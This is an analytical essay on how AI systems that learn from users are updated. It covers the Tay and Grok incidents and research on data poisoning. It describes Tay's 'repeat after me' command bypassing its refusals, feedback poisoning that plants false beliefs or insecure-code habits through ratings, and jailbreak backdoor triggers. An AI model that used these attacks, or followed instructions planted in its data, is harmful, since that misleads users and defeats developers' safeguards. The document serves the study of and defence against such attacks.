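# Who modifies an AI system that learns from its users: the users, the developer or the model

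## How a deployed AI system learns from the people who use it

Some AI systems keep changing after release because their developers train them on what users do. A chatbot company keeps conversations and ratings, and a company that sells programming tools records which suggestions programmers accept. The developer trains the model on those records and releases the updated model, and users' interactions with it produce the next batch of records. Researchers study this process as part of continual learning, a field that used to be narrower. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that older work assumed that learning happens before release and that its results are stored inside the model, two assumptions that are no longer safe.

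When an AI system learns from its users, three parties contribute to the change, and each could be said to have modified it. Outsiders supply the conversations and ratings. They include everyone whose input reaches the training process, other than the developer and the model itself. Most are ordinary users, but a few are attackers who want to change the model for their own purposes. The developer builds the training process and chooses what it records and rewards. The model produces the outputs that people react to, and in some designs it also sorts or grades the training material.

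Who counts as modifying the model matters because some proposals would ban AI that modifies itself, and it is hard to say whether such a ban covers a model retrained on its users' reactions. If the users count as making the change, a developer could run a fast, barely supervised learning loop and claim that the ban does not apply. If the developer does, the change looks like ordinary product maintenance, which few people want to outlaw. If the model does, the ban might also cover a phone keyboard that adapts to its owner's typing.

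### Weights, training and reward

A model of this kind consists of a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Different weights produce different answers to the same question.

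A model's weights are set by training rather than written by hand. A training program shows the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would shrink the gap. It then makes those changes and moves on to the next example.

That works when someone can provide the desired output. For a chatbot there is often no single right answer, only better and worse ones, so developers add reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them, and the weights shift to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is called the *reward signal*, but it is only a number that the training program reads, and the model neither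 receives anything nor needs to want anything.

### One thumbs-up, seven stages

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to shorten a cover letter, likes the result and presses the thumbs-up button. That feedback can have a lasting effect on the model's weights only through an *update pipeline*, which has seven stages: collecting, filtering, scoring, training, testing, release and reversal.

A user's rating can affect a model only if the developer has decided to record it. *Deployment data* is the record of what people do with a released system, such as their messages, ratings and accepted or rejected suggestions. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' data by default. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up on a response, the whole conversation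 may still be used for training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar rule for its consumer products. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user rates a response, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID and may use it for training.

Ratings are rare, however. Users rated about 0.6% of turns in the programmers' chat tool examined in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, or "Love Reaction". Developers therefore also look at behaviour that users didn't mean as a rating, so a person can help to train a model without pressing a button. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for feedback in what users type next, such as a request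 for clarification. Han and colleagues remark that the choice of signal often begins with "vibes". They list several signals they could have used, including whether a user continues the conversation or returns the next day, but chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the product in their second week.

Filtering decides which records stay and in what proportions. OpenAI takes steps at this stage to reduce the personal information in its training data. Han and colleagues tried removing records that would teach a model to avoid refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing was right. This helped little, so they kept nearly all the records, including adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety score to keep the model safe. They also raised the share of hearts in a dataset of one million examples from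 about 0.1%, the rate in real traffic, to 10%.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model, rather than a person, to split each follow-up message into parts and label them. Suppose the cover-letter user had replied that the employer's name was wrong, asked for a warmer tone, and asked what time the trains run. The copy should label the name correction "Fix" (any valid answer must get it right), the tone request "Spec" (a preference that suits some cases) and the train question "Null" (nothing to learn). People wrote the labelling rules, but the model helps select what its successor will learn by applying them.

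Scoring turns the remaining records into a reward signal. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in Tab, the feature of the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, start from a wish: the model should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They assign 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

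0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 0.25. (The production version also takes account of a suggestion's size.) Had the developers wanted a threshold of 50%, they could have used 0.5 and −0.5, and the same keystrokes from the same programmers would have trained a model that interrupts less often.

Chat needs an extra step because hardly any responses are rated. Han and colleagues trained a second model, a *reward model*, to predict how likely a response was to receive a heart. It can score responses that no user has seen. The developers combined its score with two others, for helpfulness and safety, both based on the judgments of expert annotators. They set the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and, in different trial versions, 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. The user's approval of a cover letter is therefore one of a million examples used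 to produce one of the three scores.

In training, the program finally changes the weights. The Tab team uses a policy gradient method, whose basic step for a single output is

Δθ = η · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

θ stands for the weights, Δθ for the change in them, *R* for the reward, and π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the model gave to output *a* in situation *s*. ∇ marks the direction in which changing the weights would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest, and η is the size of the step. A positive reward makes the output more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Han and colleagues used a different method. Their model wrote four responses to each prompt, and the program trained it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting version. The developer sets the step size and the penalty, but nobody chooses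 the value of any particular weight. The training reinforces text that the model itself wrote, although the scores derive partly from users.

The developer then tests whether the new version is good enough to release. OpenAI runs its candidates through collections of test questions, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and hands-on sessions in which experienced staff look for anything that feels wrong. It then runs an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and compares ratings and usage. Users therefore contribute to the process a second time, by helping to evaluate the new version. Han and colleagues suggest that the reward model can also be used to block any version with a low predicted rate of hearts. Using one score both to train a model and to approve it has an obvious weakness, and they advise adding separate checks of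 qualities such as accuracy and safety.

Deciding whether to release a new version of a model involves weighing mixed evidence, and at OpenAI people make that decision. The company writes that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". The decision could also follow a rule. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe testing new versions of Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, and deploying them if the results are good. They do not mention a person who approves each version.

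Reversal means putting an earlier file of weights back into service. Only someone who controls the servers can do this, which normally means the developer; users can complain or leave. Restoring the old file discards everything the model has learned since, including the cover letter's tiny influence, and there is no simple way to remove just one person's contribution. For a service as large as ChatGPT, a full rollback has taken OpenAI around 24 hours.

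### Online updates and periodic retraining

The same stages can take two hours or several months. An *online update* changes the weights in a short, repeating cycle, using fresh deployment data. *Periodic retraining* changes them at longer intervals, using stored data, usually for a named release. Tab's developers need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step. Composer's whole cycle takes about five hours, which would produce about 1,750 versions in a year if it never paused. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the first year or so after launch.

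The developer has a mathematical reason to release each update quickly. The policy gradient formula holds only for outputs that the current weights produced. An update changes the weights, so records from the previous version no longer meet this condition. To get valid records, the developer has to release the new version and record how users respond, which makes release a step in training.

Frequent updates also make safety reviews less useful. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) stresses that benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights. A week-long review can cover a named release, but if the model is updated every five hours, users will have stopped seeing the reviewed version days before the review ends. A regulator would have to examine the update pipeline instead.

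Machine-learning papers also use "online" for any training in which the model keeps generating new outputs for scoring, which can happen in a laboratory without users. Han and colleagues' model generated new responses throughout its training, but the score was based on hearts from a stored dataset, so this was periodic retraining.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

A deployed AI system's behavior can change even when its weights stay the same. Hou and colleagues use the word "harness" for everything around the model that developers or the system itself can edit, including stored memories, reusable pieces of code and standing instructions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) treats changes to the harness and changes to the weights as alternative ways to keep a model competent as the world changes.

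Memory is the most familiar example. At first, ChatGPT saved notes mainly when it had a strong cue, such as a user's instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from past chats without a request from the user. The program gives the model relevant notes along with the user's next question, which changes the answer. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a stored preference can also silently determine the settings an AI agent uses to operate other software.

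Standing instructions work in much the same way. A developer places a text called the system prompt before every conversation, and editing it can change the answers everyone gets. A user's custom instructions affect only that user.

A memory saved for one user can still affect the model's weights later. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* lists saved memories among the material that the company may use to improve its models when the setting that allows training is on.

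Anyone drafting a rule might be tempted to borrow a definition from the research literature, and one recent definition shows the danger. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, define *test-time learning* by the step

φ⁺ = Update(φ; *D*, *F*),

where φ is any part of the system open to rewriting, *D* is the input that arrives during use and *F* is feedback from users, tools or the surroundings, if there is any. The running system must then use the new state φ⁺. Both weights and memory can serve as φ. But Niu and colleagues exclude data that a developer keeps for a separate, offline training process. On a strict reading, a chatbot that notes down a user's vegetarianism is learning at test time, while Composer, whose weights all change within hours in a separate training loop, is not. A ban built on this definition would catch the note and miss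 the retraining.

Repeating text is easily mistaken for learning. If a user tells a chatbot to repeat a sentence and it does, a screenshot of the reply looks the same whether or not the model's weights have changed. A model can also apply a real correction for the rest of a chat, but Li and colleagues note that the improvement disappears with the conversation unless some update is stored. One check is to ask again from another account that shares no memory with the first. If the new behaviour appears there too, and did not before, the weights or a shared instruction have probably changed. Nobody can now run that check on Tay, because Microsoft withdrew the chatbot in 2016.

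## Finding out what changed: Microsoft's Tay chatbot

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, on 23 March 2016. It ran on Twitter and two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours later because it had been denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler. Internet users are usually said to have taught Tay to do this. If they did, Tay is a clear example of outsiders modifying an AI system. But Tay may have only repeated what people told it to repeat. In that case the users changed its output without changing the system, and a ban on self-modifying AI would not apply.

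### What Tay was supposed to learn

According to a Product Hunt user's copy of Tay's website, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so that the experience could be more personalised for the person chatting. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. One of Tay's developers similarly told BuzzFeed that Tay would get smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you" (quoted in Walker, 2016).

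None of the three statements is a promise that one user's messages will change the replies another user gets, which is what people usually mean when they say the internet corrupted Tay. A chatbot can adapt to one person by keeping notes on that person, as ChatGPT's memory does, while everyone shares the same weights.

### The first day

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, compiled the most detailed timeline for the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), using tweets and posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The first 4chan thread about Tay opened at 11:00. For almost six hours, people there baited the bot more or less at random and, in Thomas's judgement, did it no lasting harm. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay obeyed the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

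Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). That is about 100 a minute. No human had the final say over them, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst ones. Shortly after midnight, Tay announced that it needed sleep and stopped tweeting.

*Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported Microsoft's first explanation, which began "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson said on the same day that users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds like something other than learning. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), published on 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed a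 "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, admitted a "critical oversight", and took "full responsibility" for not having foreseen it.

Scholars have since argued over who deserved the blame, but Lee's post does not explain how Tay was changed. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that Lee did not say what Microsoft had overlooked. Either a learning process that accepts anything or a command that makes a bot say anything would be a vulnerability. Microsoft published no technical account, so the evidence consists of tweets, screenshots and outsiders' analyses of them.

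### Dictated replies

A "repeat after me" exchange took four messages. The user sent the phrase, Tay replied that it would do its best, the user sent a sentence, and Tay posted that sentence. In a screenshot of only the last message, the sentence looked like Tay's own opinion.

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay in ordinary conversation. Tay declined to comment on such things. The user then started the "repeat after me" game and got the remark. Nothing in Tay had to change between the two attempts, because the command bypassed whatever had produced the refusal.

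Thomas argued that a programmer must have written the command as a fixed rule, since a bot does not learn to obey orders word for word by chatting. ALICE, a 1990s chatbot whose rule files are free to copy, has a rule of this kind, and Thomas concluded that Microsoft had used those files or similar ones. Thomas inferred this from Tay's behaviour and acknowledged having no access to its code.

The share of the offensive material that came from dictation is less certain. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, reported on tens of thousands of tweets and found that dictation was "almost always" the cause. However, the post gives no count and describes its published examples as a small, non-random sample. The Verge, which also searched the tweets, attributed "many" of the nastiest to copying. Dictation therefore produced much of the worst material, and quite possibly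 most of it.

Dictation could still have trained Tay if the dictated sentences went into a store that it learned from. Thomas originally wrote that this happened and that Tay reused the sentences in later conversations. He then looked for an example, found none, and withdrew the claim.

Others have since repeated the claim. In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, published a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and its *Case Studies Page* lists Tay as a case of poisoned training data. A later version, which PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces, adds that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset towards offensive language, which Tay then repeated unprompted to innocent users. This account might rest on inside knowledge, because Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for the catalogue, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others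 Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. But the sources listed in the 2020 entry are Lee's post and a press article, so the entry gives the claim more authority but no new evidence.

### Replies that nobody dictated

Tay also produced some offensive replies without the command. In the best known, it was asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais is an atheist and replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A retrospective in the AI Incident Database presents this as language trolls had taught Tay. *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped, gives an example that looks more like learning. A user tweeted that Jews had "prolly" carried out the 9/11 attacks, and Tay soon asserted it as fact.

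One possibility is that online updates changed Tay's weights during the day. Microsoft's phrase "As it learns" suggests this. A report in the AI Incident Database also quotes an outside commentator, Mortensen, who argued that a bot can only pick up today's events from today's posts. That argument is weak because, according to Tay's website, Tay might also search on a user's behalf, and a search can fetch the news without any learning.

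A model can also rework what a user has just said without itself changing. Chatbots of the period commonly generated replies from the previous tweet or two, as the machine-learning researcher Smerity explains in *TayAndYou*. If Tay's 9/11 tweet was in the same conversation as the user's tweet, Tay's input already included the accusation.

Smerity argues that Tay was "toxic" before any user reached it. One of Tay's wittier replies matched, word for word, a reply that someone had posted a month earlier, and Smerity expects that most of the notorious ones are near copies of old text too. The match is good evidence about that one reply, but Smerity gives no count to support the general claim. If that claim is right, Microsoft itself supplied the offensive words, in public data that it described as "cleaned, and filtered". Smerity thinks it "entirely possible" that Tay did no online learning at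 all. This is compatible with Thomas's reading of the Gervais reply, which is that a program had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism in a large body of text, then attached them to the wrong person.

Users may also have changed Tay without changing its weights. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft, wrote that "Tay is a search engine". Nobody has verified this, but a bot built that way chooses its replies from a database of earlier messages. If the day's tweets went into that database, one user's abuse could appear in a stranger's conversation the same evening. Users would have altered the system itself, but an inspector who compared only the weights would miss the change. This possibility therefore matters for a ban, even though the evidence for it is weak.

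Tay's opinions did not move steadily in one direction, either. It called feminism a "cancer" but also wrote "i love feminism now", and The Verge found similarly mixed statements about Caitlyn Jenner, none of which users had told it to repeat. This looks more like a program reproducing many people's sentences than one whose views had been changed by a day of abuse, although we can't tell from this whether the sentences were old or new.

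Microsoft itself may have made the clearest change in Tay's behavior. Early in the day Tay seemed to endorse Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game industry. Later it answered questions about Gamergate with one of a few almost identical condemnations. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Tay's staff had stepped in, and Thomas took it as a hand-written rule against trolling.

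Nobody outside Microsoft has shown whether the users on Tay's first day changed its weights. Tay returned briefly on 30 March and sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, according to Know Your Meme. Microsoft called the reactivation a mistake, and it ended before anyone could test what the bot had kept from its first day.

### XiaoIce, which also learned from its users

Microsoft had reason to expect Tay to do better. Its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, launched in May 2014, had 20 million active users by August 2015 and had caused no comparable scandal. Lee hoped that Tay would repeat XiaoIce's success.

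Learning from users can't by itself explain why Tay failed, because XiaoIce also learned from its users. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) includes continuous learning from conversations among its design principles for such bots. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2018 XiaoIce took 70% of its replies from its own past conversations. Its developers had built a database of more than 30 billion message-and-reply pairs from those conversations. For each new message, XiaoIce searched the database for up to 400 candidate replies, and a ranking program chose among them. The developers also trained a neural network on the database to write replies on subjects the search didn't cover. Past conversations therefore shaped both XiaoIce's database and its network's weights, so XiaoIce depended on its users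 more deeply than anyone has shown Tay did.

Filtering is the best-documented explanation for XiaoIce's cleaner record. Zhou and colleagues removed pairs with inappropriate content and kept only replies that suited XiaoIce's persona. They also wrote a safe reply by hand to replace offensive ones and had the bot refuse some topics. These measures act before a user's words can reach anyone else. However, the paper describes the system in 2018, when Microsoft had had more than two years to learn from Tay. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay also had some filters for vulgarity. How the two bots' filters compared in March 2016 is unknown.

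Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) puts more weight on the public platform, which gave trolls access to Tay's learning. The 4chan timeline supports part of this, since anyone on Twitter could see a successful trick and copy it within minutes. But XiaoIce also ran on a public platform, Weibo, China's nearest equivalent to Twitter, and users added it to 1.5 million chat groups in its first 72 hours.

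Censorship is the weakest of the proposed explanations. *The TayTweets Debacle Is Proof of the Internet's Hopelessness*, an article in the student magazine Study Breaks, suggests that Chinese controls on speech kept XiaoIce's conversations clean. Those controls may have helped, but they don't reach users in Japan, where, BuzzFeed News notes, Microsoft's similar bot had no trouble like Tay's.

If users dictated most of Tay's offensive tweets, the "repeat after me" command alone might explain why Tay behaved differently from XiaoIce. It would help to know whether XiaoIce also had that command.

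### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The posts resembled Tay's, but xAI gave a much more specific explanation than Microsoft had.

xAI traced the behaviour to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. It added that this code was "independent of the underlying language model" and had been active for 16 hours. The update brought back old code, which put outdated instructions into Grok's system prompt. One of them told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* summarises the account, the instructions made Grok take its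 tone from users' posts on X, extremist ones included.

On this account, the weights stayed the same. The developer accidentally changed the instructions, and the bot then matched the extremism in users' posts. X's users did not need to train Grok or even coordinate.

This explanation still comes from xAI itself, and a stray instruction is less embarrassing than a bad model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that, days earlier, Musk had promoted an update that would "significantly" improve Grok's responses. So something else had changed at about the same time, and outsiders can't tell whether it included new weights. But xAI named a component, a cause and a duration, each of which its internal records could confirm or refute, whereas Lee's "critical oversight" contains no comparable detail to check.

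A week later xAI described a related fault in a newer version, Grok 4, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and answered with that. Online discussion of the first incident had led to a second, with no training in between. xAI responded by editing the instructions and published the new text.

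### Records to ask for

Public evidence is rarely enough to classify cases like these, partly because developers delete it. When Microsoft removed Tay's worst tweets, it also removed the easiest way to see what had prompted them. An investigator should ask the developer for five things.

- All versions of the weights in use around the incident, with release dates and a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if any number in the file does. Identical hashes before and after rule out a change to the weights.
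- The system prompt, hand-written rules and filters, with a history of who edited them and when. For Grok this would test xAI's explanation, and for Tay it would show where the Gamergate replies came from.
- Saved memories, and any database from which the system draws its replies. Outsiders can write to these without a user's knowledge. Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies, that used "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source.
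- Complete logs of the conversations, including everything the program added to the user's words, such as search results or other people's posts.
- The training data, with the source and date of each record. MITRE's guidance, in the copy at PromptRiskDB, recommends keeping this history and checking digital signatures, so that nobody can slip in altered data unnoticed.

An investigator can use these records to replay the incident by restoring the weights, instructions and database from before it and entering the exact input from the log. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the test needs many runs. If the old system gives the offensive reply about as often as the later one, the user prompted the reply without changing the system. If it doesn't, the investigator can swap in the later instructions, database and weights one at a time, and then in combination, until the reply appears.

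## Measuring what outsiders can change: data poisoning

Replaying an incident can show that outsiders changed a system, but not how much they could have changed it. The best evidence on that comes from researchers who attack their own models. They study *data poisoning*, which means supplying training data to change a model in a way its developer does not want. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish it from *model poisoning*, in which the attacker alters the training procedure. Outsiders normally can't take over that part of the developer's job, so they have to work through the data alone.

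### A running average under attack

The simplest system that learns from its users stores a single number, a running average of what they send. Each new input moves the average a fraction *h* of the way towards it. Suppose that ordinary inputs average *m*, that the system starts at *m*, and that a share *v* of all inputs comes from an attacker who always sends the value *a*. The typical input is now *m* + *v*(*a* − *m*), so the average drifts towards that value. Each input closes a fraction *h* of the remaining gap, and after *t* inputs the expected shift is

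(1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ) · *v* · (*a* − *m*).

If *m* = 0, *a* = 10, *v* = 0.05, *h* = 0.01 and *t* = 100, the attacker supplies one input in twenty and moves the average by about 0.32 after 100 inputs. With more inputs, the shift approaches 0.5. If the developer caps every input at 2, the attacker's 10 counts as a 2, and the shift after 100 inputs is only about 0.06.

The attacker chooses *a* and can raise *v* by working harder. The developer chooses *h* and the cap, and limits *t* by deciding how often to check and reset the system. The effects of these choices multiply, so the average doesn't move if the attacker sends nothing or the developer sets *h* to zero. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the 0.32 to the attacker, just as it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of a rectangle's area to its width.

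*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes poisoning more fully for a program that detects unusual network traffic. The program stores the average of past traffic and raises an alarm at anything further than a fixed radius from that average. An attacker can send traffic that falls just inside the radius, wait for the average to move towards it, and repeat until a real attack no longer raises an alarm.

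The number of inputs an attacker needs depends on how the program weights old and new inputs. If each new input has a fixed weight of 1/*n*, an attacker who controls all the traffic needs *n* inputs to move the average by one radius. If the program weights everything it has ever seen equally, the number of inputs needed grows exponentially with the distance. With *n* = 1,000, moving the average by three radii takes 3,000 inputs in the first design and at least 19,000 in the second. But the second design also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of online updates.

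Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helps much more. Under Kloft and Laskov's update rule with a fixed weight, an attacker who supplies 5% of it can move the average by at most about a nineteenth of a radius in expectation, however long the attack lasts. This assumes that the other 95% stays the same and that the program keeps accepting it.

### Two hundred ratings about an imaginary animal

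A chatbot has billions of weights instead of one number, and its users can't send it a value. They can write prompts and rate the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that is enough to put a false belief into a model. Its method, *feedback poisoning*, is data poisoning that uses only the prompts and ratings open to any user.

Training can only reinforce answers that the model itself has written, so an attacker must first get the model to produce the false statement. Hillel and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did this with a prompt that tells the model to choose at random between two statements, one accurate and one describing an invented animal, the "wag", as real. The attacker gives a thumbs-up whenever the model produces the false statement. The random choice matters because the attacker can't rate a statement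 that never appears, and training can barely raise the probability of one that always appears.

Models often followed the instruction. The false statement appeared about 47% of the time with Qwen 2.5 and 68% with Zephyr, both models with 7 billion parameters (roughly, weights). It appeared 43% of the time with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5, so the trick doesn't depend on a weak model.

Hillel and colleagues constructed 200 records of the kind such a user would leave behind, rather than attacking a live service. They mixed these with 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr on all 2,000 with KTO, a method that learns from separate positive and negative ratings. They then asked the updated model about wags without mentioning a random choice.

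After training, the model chose the false claim over the accurate one 51% of the time, up from 5%, or 65% of the time if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question itself. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the weaker attack left the model choosing at about chance, and the stronger one made it favour the false claim. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at about 60%, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the change.

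The same method worked on more serious subjects. For false financial news, such as a false report of a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. In a third experiment, the attacker rewarded programs that skip a security check when they connect to a sensitive service, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. When offered a secure and an insecure version, the updated model preferred the insecure one 53% of the time. It also wrote the insecure version in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests.

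Poisoning had much less effect on open-ended questions about wags and financial news. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers when it had to reply in its own words. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. Hillel and colleagues suggest that introducing a new concept against what a model already knows is harder than making it favour one familiar habit over another. Programmers sometimes skip the security check, so the model had presumably seen code with and without it many times.

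*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar difference between what models choose and what they write. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, models learned to rank the attacker's response above the alternative in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. The experiment used DPO, which widens the gap in likelihood between a preferred and a rejected response but doesn't directly make the preferred one likely. Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO and found an effect of 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open-ended answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but KTO reached 65%.

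An outsider who can only submit prompts and ratings is much weaker than one who can edit the dataset, at least when the aim is to make the model repeat a false claim in open-ended answers. When Hillel and colleagues wrote training examples directly, again poisoning 10% of 2,000, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of those answers.

The paper lists three limits: the experiments mainly tested one training method, covered only a few subjects, and used openly available models without whatever safeguards commercial services have. The simulation also puts every poisoned rating in the training set, whereas a real developer might discard some or never sample them.

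On the other hand, an attacker has more influence when few users rate replies. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies and its users rate 6,000 of them, or 0.6%, the rate in the programmers' chat tool mentioned earlier. Someone who adds 200 more ratings is responsible for 0.02% of the replies but about 3% of the ratings.

### The number of poisoned examples and their share

A large user base may dilute one person's influence less than developers have tended to assume. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from the original 34%. That is an increase of 39 percentage points with about 1% of the examples poisoned, compared with 47 points in the earlier run, where 10% were poisoned. If the effect were proportional to the attacker's share, as it is with the running average,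 the increase would have fallen to about 5 points.

Earlier work had suggested the opposite. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an attacker among the people a developer hires to compare a model's responses. The attacker adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one, so that the model will later stop refusing harmful requests that contain the word. This hidden rule is called a *backdoor*, and the word is its *trigger*.

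Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, 212 in all, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy at recognising the safer response fell from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The chatbot trained on that reward model was harder to corrupt, and the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. One reason is that the attacker had no control over what the chatbot wrote during the second stage, and the reward model could only reward harmful answers that the chatbot produced.

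Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned examples probably mattered more than the number, because the attack worked less well after training twice on data with 3% poison than after training once on data with 5%. But repeating a poisoned example is not the same as adding a new one. Their dataset also had a fixed size, so the number and the share rose together in the main experiments, and we can't separate their effects from those results.

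Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did separate them in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish into the ordinary training documents. They wanted the model to write normally until it encountered the trigger and then produce nonsense.

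One hundred documents failed, but 250 succeeded in models of every size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share more than twenty times smaller, yet the attack worked about equally well. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

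Dilution protects a running average because every ordinary input pulls the number back towards *m* and undoes a little of the attacker's work. It may not protect these models because most of a language model's ordinary data have little to do with the attacker's target. Ten thousand ratings of recipes, poems and spreadsheets, for example, contain hardly anything about a fall in the S&P 500. Hillel and colleagues' hypothesis is that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones push it in unrelated directions and so fail to cancel them.

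A small change to the model shows the effect. Suppose the system keeps a separate average for each subject, and only the attacker writes about wags. After *N* inputs from the attacker, the average for wags has moved by

(1 − (1 − *h*)ᴺ) · (*a* − *m*).

The shift no longer depends on the share *v*. With *h* = 0.01, *a* = 10 and *N* = 100, it is about 6.3, whether other people have sent a thousand messages on other subjects or a billion. The developer's *h* and cap still matter as before. A real model doesn't separate subjects this neatly, but an invented animal or a secret trigger comes close to being a separate subject.

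If this explanation is right, the share of poisoned data should matter again when the clean data directly contradict the falsehood. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested something close to this by continuing to train Qwen 2.5 models on text about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. Each passage gave either the true answer or a plausible false one. With 10% of the passages false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. With half of them false, the models gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and the rate passed 55% only when at least 90% were false. Dilution therefore works when the clean data cover the same subject, so a lone attacker will have more success spreading a falsehood about an obscure company than about Paris.

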